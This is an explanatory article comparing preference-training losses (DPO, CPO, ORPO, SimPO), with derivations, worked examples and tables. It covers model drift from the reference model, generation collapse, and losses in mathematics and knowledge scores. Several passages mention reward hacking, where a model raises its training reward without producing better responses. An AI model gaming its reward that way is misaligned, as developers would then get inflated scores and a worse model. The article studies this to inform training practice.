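# What is lost when preference training drops the reference model: drift, degeneration and capability loss

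## What is the reference model, and what does training without it remove?

Preference training is one of the last stages of building a chat model. Developers record which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to favour that response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, involves two copies of the model. Training updates one copy and keeps the other, the reference model, frozen as it was before preference training began. The reference model's probabilities are used to calculate the loss, the number that training reduces.

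In 2024, three groups of researchers published preference-training methods that leave out the frozen reference model: CPO, ORPO and SimPO. Their reference-free preference losses depend only on the probabilities from the model being trained, which saves memory and computing time. But in DPO, the reference model is the only part of the loss that ties the trained model to its starting point. A model that moves far from that point may lose skills it had or, in bad cases, the ability to write a coherent sentence. How often that happens, and whether a reference model would have prevented it, depends partly on the exact form of the losses.

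### Tokens, log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these token probabilities:

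$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its number of tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ everything before that token, and $\pi$ the model. A product of several hundred fractions is extremely small, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The resulting log-probability, measured in nats, is zero for a response the model is certain to write and negative for any other. A response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −80 averages −0.8 nats per token, or a typical token probability of about 0.45. Nearly every extra token lowers the total, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones whatever their quality, and each loss needs a way to handle this.

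A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to reproduce example responses. The loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the response $y$ given the prompt $x$, $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$. Preference training usually starts from the resulting model, and the reference model is usually a copy of it.

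SFT alone cannot teach a preference, because nothing in its loss penalizes a bad response. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* by fine-tuning OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the better responses in a dialogue dataset. The log-probability of the worse responses also rose, sometimes above that of the better ones. The model had learned what dialogue looks like but little about which responses people prefer. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for winning) and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for losing).

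The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers to a prompt about half the time, and training shifts the split to 90:10. The KL divergence is then about 0.37 nats. If the trained model dropped the second answer altogether, the divergence would rise to 0.69 nats. If it instead always gave a third answer, to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. The KL divergence is therefore much larger when a model adopts answers the reference model almost never gave than when it narrows to answers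 that were already common.

### How the reference model gets into the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model on preference pairs, so that it gave each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then trained the language model to maximize that score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

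$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ is an average over responses the model writes, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives several reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, so its scores mean little once the language model drifts away from such text. The penalty also preserves variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as preventing reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without producing better responses.

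DPO starts from this same objective and gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. Write the KL divergence as an average of log-ratios, and the task becomes to minimize the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Fold the reward into the denominator of the logarithm, and the expression turns into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so that particular distribution is the best possible model:

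$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model, then, is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

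Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only differences between rewards. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, group the terms by model, and the result is the DPO loss:

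$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Training averages this over all pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for one summarization task.

The number inside $\sigma$ is the pair's margin. At a margin of zero the loss is 0.69, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is close to 1 for a badly misordered pair and approaches zero for a pair that the model already separates well. The reference model supplies one fixed number per pair, which shifts the point where this weight falls off. The training program never calculates a KL divergence. Liu and colleagues call the constraint implicit,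 and it was exact only for the ideal model of the derivation. Only experiments can show how firmly it holds a real model trained on a finite set of pairs.

### Three losses without a reference model

The most direct way to drop the reference model is to pretend that it has no opinion. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this for machine translation. Their complaint about DPO was practical: a second model takes up memory and has to run on every example. They replaced $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a uniform distribution, one that gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms are then equal and cancel. Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-probabilities that the model in training gives the chosen and rejected responses. With one further term, the CPO loss reads:

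$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ell_w-\ell_l\right]\right)-\ell_w$$

The last term of CPO's loss is plain SFT on the chosen response. Xu and colleagues derive it by requiring the model to stay within a small KL divergence of the distribution of preferred translations. CPO therefore anchors the model to the preferred data, whereas DPO anchors it to the model as it was before training.

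The CPO paper also offers a theorem to justify replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution. It shows that, up to a constant, the reference-free part of the CPO loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference model already matches the preferred data perfectly. No such model exists during training, and the usual reference is the SFT checkpoint, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CPO will behave like DPO as people actually run it. With a uniform reference in the RLHF objective, the penalty becomes a bonus for varied output, because a model is closest to uniform when it spreads its probability evenly. The starting model no longer appears in the formula. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can also be read as a method with a uniform reference.

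SimPO is the barest of the three. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to the cost of the reference model, and also to a mismatch. When a trained model writes text, no reference model is present, so a response can earn a high DPO reward and still be unlikely to appear. They measured this on a DPO-trained model. Among the training pairs that its DPO reward put in the right order, almost half had a chosen response with the lower average log-probability, meaning the log-probability divided by the number of tokens. Their loss uses that average directly:

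$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The target margin $\gamma$ is a fixed amount by which the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's before the margin turns positive. SimPO has no reference model and no supervised term. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model produced long, repetitive text. They recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. That $\beta$ is some twenty times DPO's usual 0.1, but it multiplies the average log-probability per token, whereas DPO's multiplies a total. For a response of 100 tokens, a SimPO $\beta$ of 2 therefore weights the total log-probability by 0.02, a fifth of DPO's usual value.

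ORPO came out of a different ambition, to merge SFT and preference training into one stage that starts from a pretrained model. Hong and colleagues take the average log-probability of a response and turn it back into a probability, $P_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is in effect the typical probability of one of its tokens. From this they form the odds, $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$, and the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

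$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO's designers used small weights in their main runs: 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2. They chose a ratio of odds over a ratio of probabilities because the latter requires a more extreme contrast between the chosen and rejected responses to lower the loss. They warned that too extreme a contrast suppresses the tokens of rejected responses too much and may cause degeneration. They meant ORPO to start from the pretrained model, but in a later comparison Meng and colleagues started it from an SFT checkpoint, like the other methods, and report that this worked better.

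Unlike SimPO, CPO and ORPO include a supervised term on the chosen response, which directly raises the loss when that response becomes less likely. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it can fall while both responses become less likely.

### One pair under four losses

For example, the model being trained might give a chosen response of 100 tokens a log-probability of −80 and a rejected response of 150 tokens a log-probability of −150. The reference model gives them −90 and −145, so the chosen response has gained 10 nats since the start of training and the rejected one has lost 5. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the difference of 15 by 0.1, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20.

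SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ multiplies the averages, −0.8 and −1.0 nats per token, by 2 to get rewards of −1.6 and −2.0. The chosen response is ahead by 0.4, but subtracting the target margin of 1 leaves −0.6, for a loss of about 1.04. So the same pair nearly satisfies the DPO objective, which gives it 0.18 of the maximum weight, while SimPO still gives it 0.65. Just to raise the −0.6 to zero, the gap between the averages would have to grow from 0.2 to 0.5 nats per token. Training could do this without making the chosen response any more likely, by lowering the rejected response's total log-probability from −150 to −195.

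The other two losses, with $\beta=0.1$ for CPO, give different verdicts again:

| Loss | Reference model | Supervised term | Divides by length | Margin | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| SimPO | no | no | yes | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| CPO | no | yes | no | 7.0 | 0.001 |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes | 0.34 | 0.54 |

CPO's margin of 7.0 is DPO's margin of 1.5 plus the 5.5 that DPO subtracts using the reference model. The starting model already favoured the chosen response by 55 nats, mostly because the rejected response is 50 tokens longer. DPO subtracts this initial lead, while CPO counts all of it. On this pair, CPO's preference term therefore contributes almost no gradient, and most of the remaining training signal comes from the supervised term. The supervised term also dominates in ORPO, but because the preference term has a small weight. With $\lambda=0.1$,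 the preference term adds only 0.05 to a supervised loss of 0.80.

These losses show that removing the reference model changes which pairs keep affecting training, and for how long. The direction of the change depends on what replaces it. This pair stops having much effect sooner under CPO than under DPO, and much later under SimPO. The losses don't show which method trains the better model.

### What might go wrong

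Most of the evidence on the practical effects of training without a reference model comes from a few datasets and tests. UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset, mainly about helpfulness, that many of the comparisons use for training. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 questions and has GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, judge each answer against its own. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), contains 8,500 grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences, hard sciences and other fields.

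AlpacaEval 2 measures what preference training is meant to improve. GSM8K and MMLU measure abilities it should leave unchanged, so a drop on either after training is a capability loss. Both are easy tests by the standards of late 2026, but that matters less here because each model is compared with the same model before training. The models are also dated. Meng and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in 2024, and much of the other benchmark evidence concerns models of about that size.

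The concern that dropping the reference model could do worse than lower a model's score dates back to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues tested a cruder loss with no reference model, which only raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The loss was usable on simple movie-review text, but on the task of summarizing Reddit posts, the model wrote a few relevant words and then repeated "when" until the end of the response. The researchers attributed this to lowering a probability without any constraint.

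The crude loss lacked both a reference model and the weight that fades as a pair becomes well separated, so its failure does not show the effect of removing the reference model alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Rafailov and colleagues cite the same failure as evidence that this weight is important. SimPO, CPO and ORPO all have a fading weight, so the result does not directly apply to them.

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned SimPO runs, which they attributed to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. But they conceded that, with nothing in the loss to hold the model near the reference, reward hacking could happen in principle, and then "the model might achieve a low loss but degenerate". *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) reported SimPO runs that ended in generation collapse, where one or a few tokens or word forms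 take over nearly everything a model writes. These runs started from pretrained models and trained all the weights for a long time. Training with a closely related loss also led to collapse, even with a reference model added.

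## How far do models drift from their starting point?

Generation collapse is an extreme outcome. In more ordinary runs, researchers measure drift as the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. In the most detailed comparison so far, SimPO's best run drifted less than DPO's in total and about as much per token. Dropping the reference model didn't make the model drift far, at least in well-tuned runs. But the numbers depend heavily on whose text researchers use for the measurement and which runs they compare.

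### Drift on dataset responses

Meng and colleagues tracked KL divergence while training Mistral 7B with DPO and with SimPO at several values of $\beta$. They measured it on held-out chosen responses, which came from the dataset rather than the model. SimPO's divergence stayed "reasonably small". Raising $\beta$ lowered the divergence for both methods, and at high values it lowered DPO's more.

In DPO, a larger $\beta$ probably lets the model stay closer to its starting point, because each pair loses most of its influence on training after a smaller change in the model. The trained model and the reference model are identical before the first training step, so every pair starts at a margin of zero. At a margin of 3, a pair's gradient weight is only about 5% of its maximum. To reach that margin, the chosen response's log-probability must rise by 30 nats relative to the rejected one's at $\beta=0.1$,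 but by only 6 nats at $\beta=0.5$.

SimPO's initial margin depends on the starting model. Suppose that model gives the rejected response the higher average log-probability, by 0.3 nats per token. Training then has to close that gap before the margin can turn positive, whatever the value of $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ only increases the weight on such a pair. So although raising $\beta$ can shrink DPO's drift almost to nothing, SimPO still has to move far enough to reverse the pairs that the starting model had in the wrong order. Gorbatovski and colleagues saw something similar when they added a $\beta$ to ORPO's odds-ratio comparison. Even at high $\beta$, its divergence did not start near zero, which they attribute to the lack of any explicit constraint towards the reference model.

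How tightly DPO holds a model to its reference depends on $\beta$, and people who tune for benchmark scores often loosen that hold by lowering $\beta$. In the Mistral 7B runs of Meng and colleagues, a smaller $\beta$ could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score despite the higher divergence. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little value, though in some settings, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, they got better results with a large $\beta$, for example 10. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for DPO's best setting on Llama 3.1 8B, they found $\beta=0.003$, over thirty times smaller than the usual 0.1, so the reference model may do very little to restrain a DPO run with a top score.

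Measuring drift on dataset responses can also understate how far the model's own responses have drifted. Suppose training leads the model to open one response in ten with an odd token that the reference model gave a one-in-a-million chance. Every normal opening is still 90% as likely as before, so the log-probability of a typical chosen response falls by only 0.1 nats. On the model's own responses, the change in the first token alone adds about 1.1 nats to the KL divergence, and any strange text that follows adds more.

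### Drift in the models' own responses

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the text that trained models write. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness. They tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, another dataset with the same themes, to resemble releasing a model to users whose questions differ from the training data. A separate reward model scored the responses. The project took roughly 86,000 GPU hours, presumably mostly for a wide search over settings.

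The comparison covered DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response. As Ahrabian and colleagues point out, length-normalized DPO is close to SimPO with a different margin for every pair. Write $\bar{\ell}$ for an average log-probability, and its margin is

$$\beta\left[\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_w)-\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_l)\right]-\beta\left[\bar{\ell}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\bar{\ell}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\right]$$

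The first bracket is the same as in SimPO, and the second replaces the fixed $\gamma$. In the worked example from the previous section, the reference model's averages were −0.90 for the chosen response and −0.97 for the rejected one. With $\beta=2$, length-normalized DPO subtracts about 0.13 where SimPO subtracts 1. Its margin is therefore already positive, at 0.27, while SimPO's is −0.6 and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. Length-normalized DPO is a better comparison for SimPO than ordinary DPO is, because it treats length the same way as SimPO and differs mainly in using a reference model to set the target.

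At their best settings, the three methods had similar mean reward-model scores. Compared with DPO, SimPO scored 2.7% higher and length-normalized DPO scored 0.3% higher. DPO's KL divergence was 55.0. SimPO's was 20.7% lower than DPO's, and length-normalized DPO's was 26.0% lower than DPO's.

Taken at face value, this says that a method with no reference model stayed closer to the starting point than DPO did. However, Ahrabian and colleagues computed the divergence by adding up log-probability differences over a response, so a longer response has more tokens over which to accumulate it. SimPO's responses were 22.9% shorter than DPO's, and those of length-normalized DPO were 15.9% shorter. Dividing the mean divergence by the mean length gives a rough correction. The last column of this table is such a calculation from the published averages, and Ahrabian and colleagues do not report it themselves:

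| Method | Reference model | KL divergence per response | Mean length in tokens | Divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 55.0 | 119.8 | 0.46 |
| SimPO | no | 43.6 | 92.4 | 0.47 |
| Length-normalized DPO | yes | 40.7 | 100.8 | 0.40 |

SimPO's apparent advantage over DPO disappears when drift is measured per token. SimPO drifted about 3% more than DPO, a difference too small to mean much, and about 17% more than length-normalized DPO. The 17% gap is consistent with the margins, but it comes from one model and one best run per method.

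A divergence of 55 means that the trained model typically gives its own response about $10^{24}$ times the probability that the starting model gives it. Spread over 120 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.6 per token.

The per-token figures divide drift by response length, which treats it as evenly spread over the response. If most of it occurs in the first few words, shortening the response reduces total divergence only slightly, and dividing by length overcorrects. Learning to stop earlier is also a change in the model's behaviour, so the division removes some real drift. Ahrabian and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7, kept only the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability at each step, and cut responses off at 256 tokens. These settings favour the model's likelier responses, so the figures mostly leave out rare, strange ones.

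### Best runs and typical runs

A comparison of best runs shows what a method can do after a thorough search, which most developers can't afford. The result also depends on how thorough the search was for each method. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, but 6 values of $\beta$ for length-normalized DPO and 5 for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to produce an outstanding run. They tested all three methods with several learning rates and either one or three passes over the data.

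DPO had the lower divergence when the comparison covered the top 10% of each method's runs, reversing the order found in the top 1%. But many DPO runs stayed close to the SFT model because they had failed to learn anything beyond it. DPO's quality also fell faster than SimPO's away from the best setting. Its best run won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO's best run, but its 75th-percentile run won only 44.3% against SimPO's 75th-percentile run.

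Ahrabian and colleagues nonetheless warn that SimPO could cause "drastic divergence" and losses on other benchmarks because it has no reference model, and they suggest length-normalized DPO where this is a concern. But in their own best runs, SimPO's total divergence was only about 7% above that of length-normalized DPO. They did not test other benchmarks, and they still recommend trying SimPO first, mainly because it worked over a wider range of settings.

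Gorbatovski and colleagues reached a different conclusion about robustness. In their runs on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, methods with a reference model were generally more stable as the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$ changed, though their best scores were no higher. These runs used learning rates of at most one millionth, the lowest value that Ahrabian and colleagues tried. Neither ranking of the methods by stability is likely to hold for every range of settings, and raw divergences can't be compared across papers.

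### Drift for the same performance

It is fairer to compare methods by how much drift each needs to reach a given level of quality. For eight preference losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted the best quality reached at each level of KL divergence, measured on responses sampled from the trained models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results split mainly between losses that compare two responses with each other and losses that score each response separately, with the first group doing better. That group includes DPO, which uses a reference model, and SimPO and ORPO, which do not, so the presence of a reference model did not separate good trade-offs from bad ones. On the 3-billion-parameter model, no clear split appeared.

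Reference-free methods can also differ in how much they improve responses for a similar amount of drift. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with SimPO and with a variant that learns only from tokens whose probability under the model is below the average for that response. These made up about 40% of tokens at the start of training and just under half by the end. Across many settings, the variant produced better-rated responses than SimPO at a similar KL divergence. Training on fewer tokens did not produce this benefit by itself. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score, Mistral 7B reached 27.1% with SimPO and 28.9% with the variant, but only 23.3% when Yoon and colleagues picked the same share of tokens at random. They conclude that some of SimPO's drift comes from training on tokens that have little to do with what people prefer.

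*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the least favourable measurement for SimPO. It compares SFT, SimPO and two kinds of reinforcement learning for training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions. At the same accuracy on the new task, SFT and SimPO moved further from the starting model than either reinforcement learning method and lost more of the model's earlier abilities.

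The missing reference model doesn't by itself explain this, because the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty either. Those runs trained on responses the model had just written, whereas the SimPO runs used correct answers from the SFT data and incorrect ones from an external model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not include DPO, so their experiment can't show whether a reference model would have reduced SimPO's drift. The SimPO loss printed in their paper also lacks the division by response length, and Meng and colleagues got long, repetitive text when they left it out. The result is stronger evidence about the risk of training on other models' responses than about SimPO as people normally use it.

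### Why drift alone does not show harm

Preference training is supposed to change the model, so some drift is intended. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose a trained model opens every answer with a polite phrase that the starting model would have used one time in a thousand. That adds 6.9 nats to the divergence for every response without reducing the model's abilities. If the trained model also gets a sum wrong by writing an incorrect digit that the starting model would have written one time in ten, the divergence grows by only 2.3 nats.

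*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) treats KL divergence as a budget, and training can use a large amount of it without improving the model, or while making it worse. The paper cites 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues in which this happened both with fixed datasets and with training on fresh responses. On this view, drift should be judged by how much it improves the model, and low total drift doesn't guarantee an improvement.

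Still, drift and forgetting tend to go together. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the KL divergence on the new task with the fall in scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU. In their language-model experiments, a quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task, where they could measure everything more exactly, it accounted for 96%. How far the model's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in that task, depending on how they measured the distance.

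Their divergence runs in the opposite direction from the RLHF objective's. It averages over responses that the *starting* model would write, so it is far more sensitive to responses the trained model has stopped giving. In the earlier example of two equally common answers, reducing one of them to one time in a thousand gives a divergence of 0.69 nats in the usual direction but 2.8 in the reverse. The reverse direction therefore seems well suited to detecting lost abilities, although the usual direction did nearly as well in the image task, at 93%.

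*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between the same reversed divergence and the drop on other tasks across its models, training methods and datasets. That corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. The estimates used only 100 examples each, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Both papers mainly compare SFT with reinforcement learning on specific tasks, and the relationship could be different for preference training, where much of the drift may be in tone and length. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't explain how a shift on the new task damages older abilities. A large KL divergence is therefore a good reason to test a preference-trained model on mathematics and general knowledge, but it can't replace those tests.

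## What happens to reasoning and knowledge scores?

Preference training often makes a model worse at arithmetic, and most of the decline also appears under DPO, which keeps the reference model. The fullest evidence is in an appendix where Meng and colleagues tested their trained models on six standard benchmarks of skills that their preference data did not target.

The experiments used four setups. The two Base setups started from a pretrained Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, which was fine-tuned on public chat data and then trained on the responses already in UltraFeedback. The two Instruct setups started from the developers' chat versions of these models. Each chat model wrote five new responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst to form a pair.

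This table gives three of the six tests. Each cell lists the scores for the starting model, DPO and SimPO, in that order. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Setup | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 | 60.1 / 58.5 / 59.2 | 40.4 / 53.1 / 50.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 | 60.4 / 60.5 / 60.5 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 68.4 |
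| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 | 64.9 / 64.3 / 64.0 | 45.3 / 53.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 | 67.1 / 66.9 / 65.6 | 51.7 / 59.0 / 60.7 |

On GSM8K, scores fell by an average of 11.0 points with SimPO and 8.3 with DPO, so DPO lost three quarters as much despite keeping its reference model. SimPO finished 7 points below DPO on Llama-3-Base and 5 points below on Mistral-Instruct, but slightly above it in the other two setups. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between two models has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so SimPO's two small leads are not meaningful, but its two deficits are probably real, at least for those models.

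Knowledge scores barely moved, with MMLU falling by at most 1.4 points under SimPO and 1.6 under DPO. TruthfulQA rose by as much as 14 points under SimPO, and ARC, a set of school science questions, rose in all four setups. Meng and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback contains prompts resembling these tests. A developer who looked only at the average of the six tests could miss the damage. For SimPO on Llama-3-Base, that average rose from 62.3% to 63.4% while GSM8K fell by nearly 15 points.

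### Methods that kept the mathematics

Meng and colleagues trained seven other methods in the same setups. Besides CPO and ORPO, they included two older reference-free losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF, and three relatives of DPO that keep the reference model. Of these, R-DPO adds a correction for response length, IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that has a fixed target, and KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad. These are the results for Llama-3-Instruct, sorted by the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score:

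| Method | Reference model | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SLiC-HF | no | yes | 26.9 | 66.6 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| CPO | no | yes | 28.9 | 67.4 |
| RRHF | no | yes | 31.3 | 66.1 |
| KTO | yes | no | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| IPO | yes | no | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| DPO | yes | no | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| R-DPO | yes | no | 41.1 | 43.9 |
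| SimPO | no | no | 44.7 | 50.7 |

The four methods with a supervised term lost at most about 4 points on GSM8K, and the five without one lost at least 10. This split doesn't match which methods use a reference model. R-DPO uses one and did worst here. Averaged over all four setups, it lost 11.3 points. Among the methods without a reference model, SimPO lost slightly less than that, while CPO gained 0.6 and ORPO gained 2.5.

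However, the methods that kept their mathematics scores also improved least at chat. The supervised term may have protected GSM8K scores mainly by limiting how much the model learned from the preferences. If so, CPO and ORPO still face the trade-off between chat and mathematics, and they give up some improvement in chat to preserve mathematics.

Mistral-Base is a counterexample. ORPO scored 42.2% on GSM8K, 14 points above the starting model and 20 above DPO, even though its AlpacaEval 2 score was close to DPO's (14.7% against 15.1%). ORPO also did well on GSM8K with Llama-3-Base, scoring 50.0% against 46.9% for CPO and 46.3% for the starting model.

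A supervised term doesn't always prevent a drop in scores, either. RRHF has one, but its GSM8K score on Mistral-Base still fell from 28.1% to 4.8%. Its MMLU score fell by less than 3 points, so the model may have stopped writing out answers that the scorer could read, but Meng and colleagues don't investigate this. They credit ORPO's supervised term for its good results in mathematics, and adding such a term to SimPO recovered much of the lost GSM8K score in a later Llama 3 experiment.

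### The cost of a higher learning rate

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers responded by training Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and testing the results on ZeroEval, a test suite whose prompts contain no worked examples.

At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, SimPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, from 26.0% to 44.6% with little effect on mathematics or general knowledge. GSM8K, the mathematics test, fell from 78.5% to 77.0%, and MMLU, the general knowledge test, rose from 61.7% to 62.3%. Doubling the learning rate to $10^{-6}$ raised AlpacaEval 2 by another 9 points, to 53.7%, but lowered GSM8K by about 20 points, to 57.4%, and MMLU by about 7, to 54.9%. The researchers had released the model trained at the higher rate.

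None of these runs had a reference model, so its absence can't explain why one of them was so much worse. Training without one may still make a high learning rate more harmful, but testing that would require repeating the runs with DPO.

The results also weaken the finding that knowledge survives. The released model, or one with an identical AlpacaEval 2 score, lost only 0.6 points on MMLU in the earlier test format, which puts five solved examples before each question. Without examples it lost 6.8 points. On GSM8K it lost 13 points with examples and 21 without. Perhaps the examples help the model answer in the expected format, and part of the loss is in following that format rather than in knowledge or reasoning. Whatever the cause, people who use the model without examples still get worse answers.

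Gemma 2 9B behaved differently, although Meng and colleagues prepared its data in the same way, with UltraFeedback prompts and responses that Gemma generated. SimPO with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ raised AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 71.0%, left GSM8K unchanged at 87.4% and lowered MMLU by 1.2 points. DPO raised GSM8K to 88.5%. Meng and colleagues suspect some underlying difference between the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, but they haven't identified it. The Gemma results show that the large GSM8K losses of 2024 are not an inevitable result of SimPO, or of preference training in general.

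### Why mathematics?

Meng and colleagues suggest several explanations for the fall on GSM8K: the choice of training data, the training settings, mismatched chat templates, and a weakness in how preference losses treat mathematical pairs. They did not test these explanations, but the learning-rate experiment supports the role of the settings.

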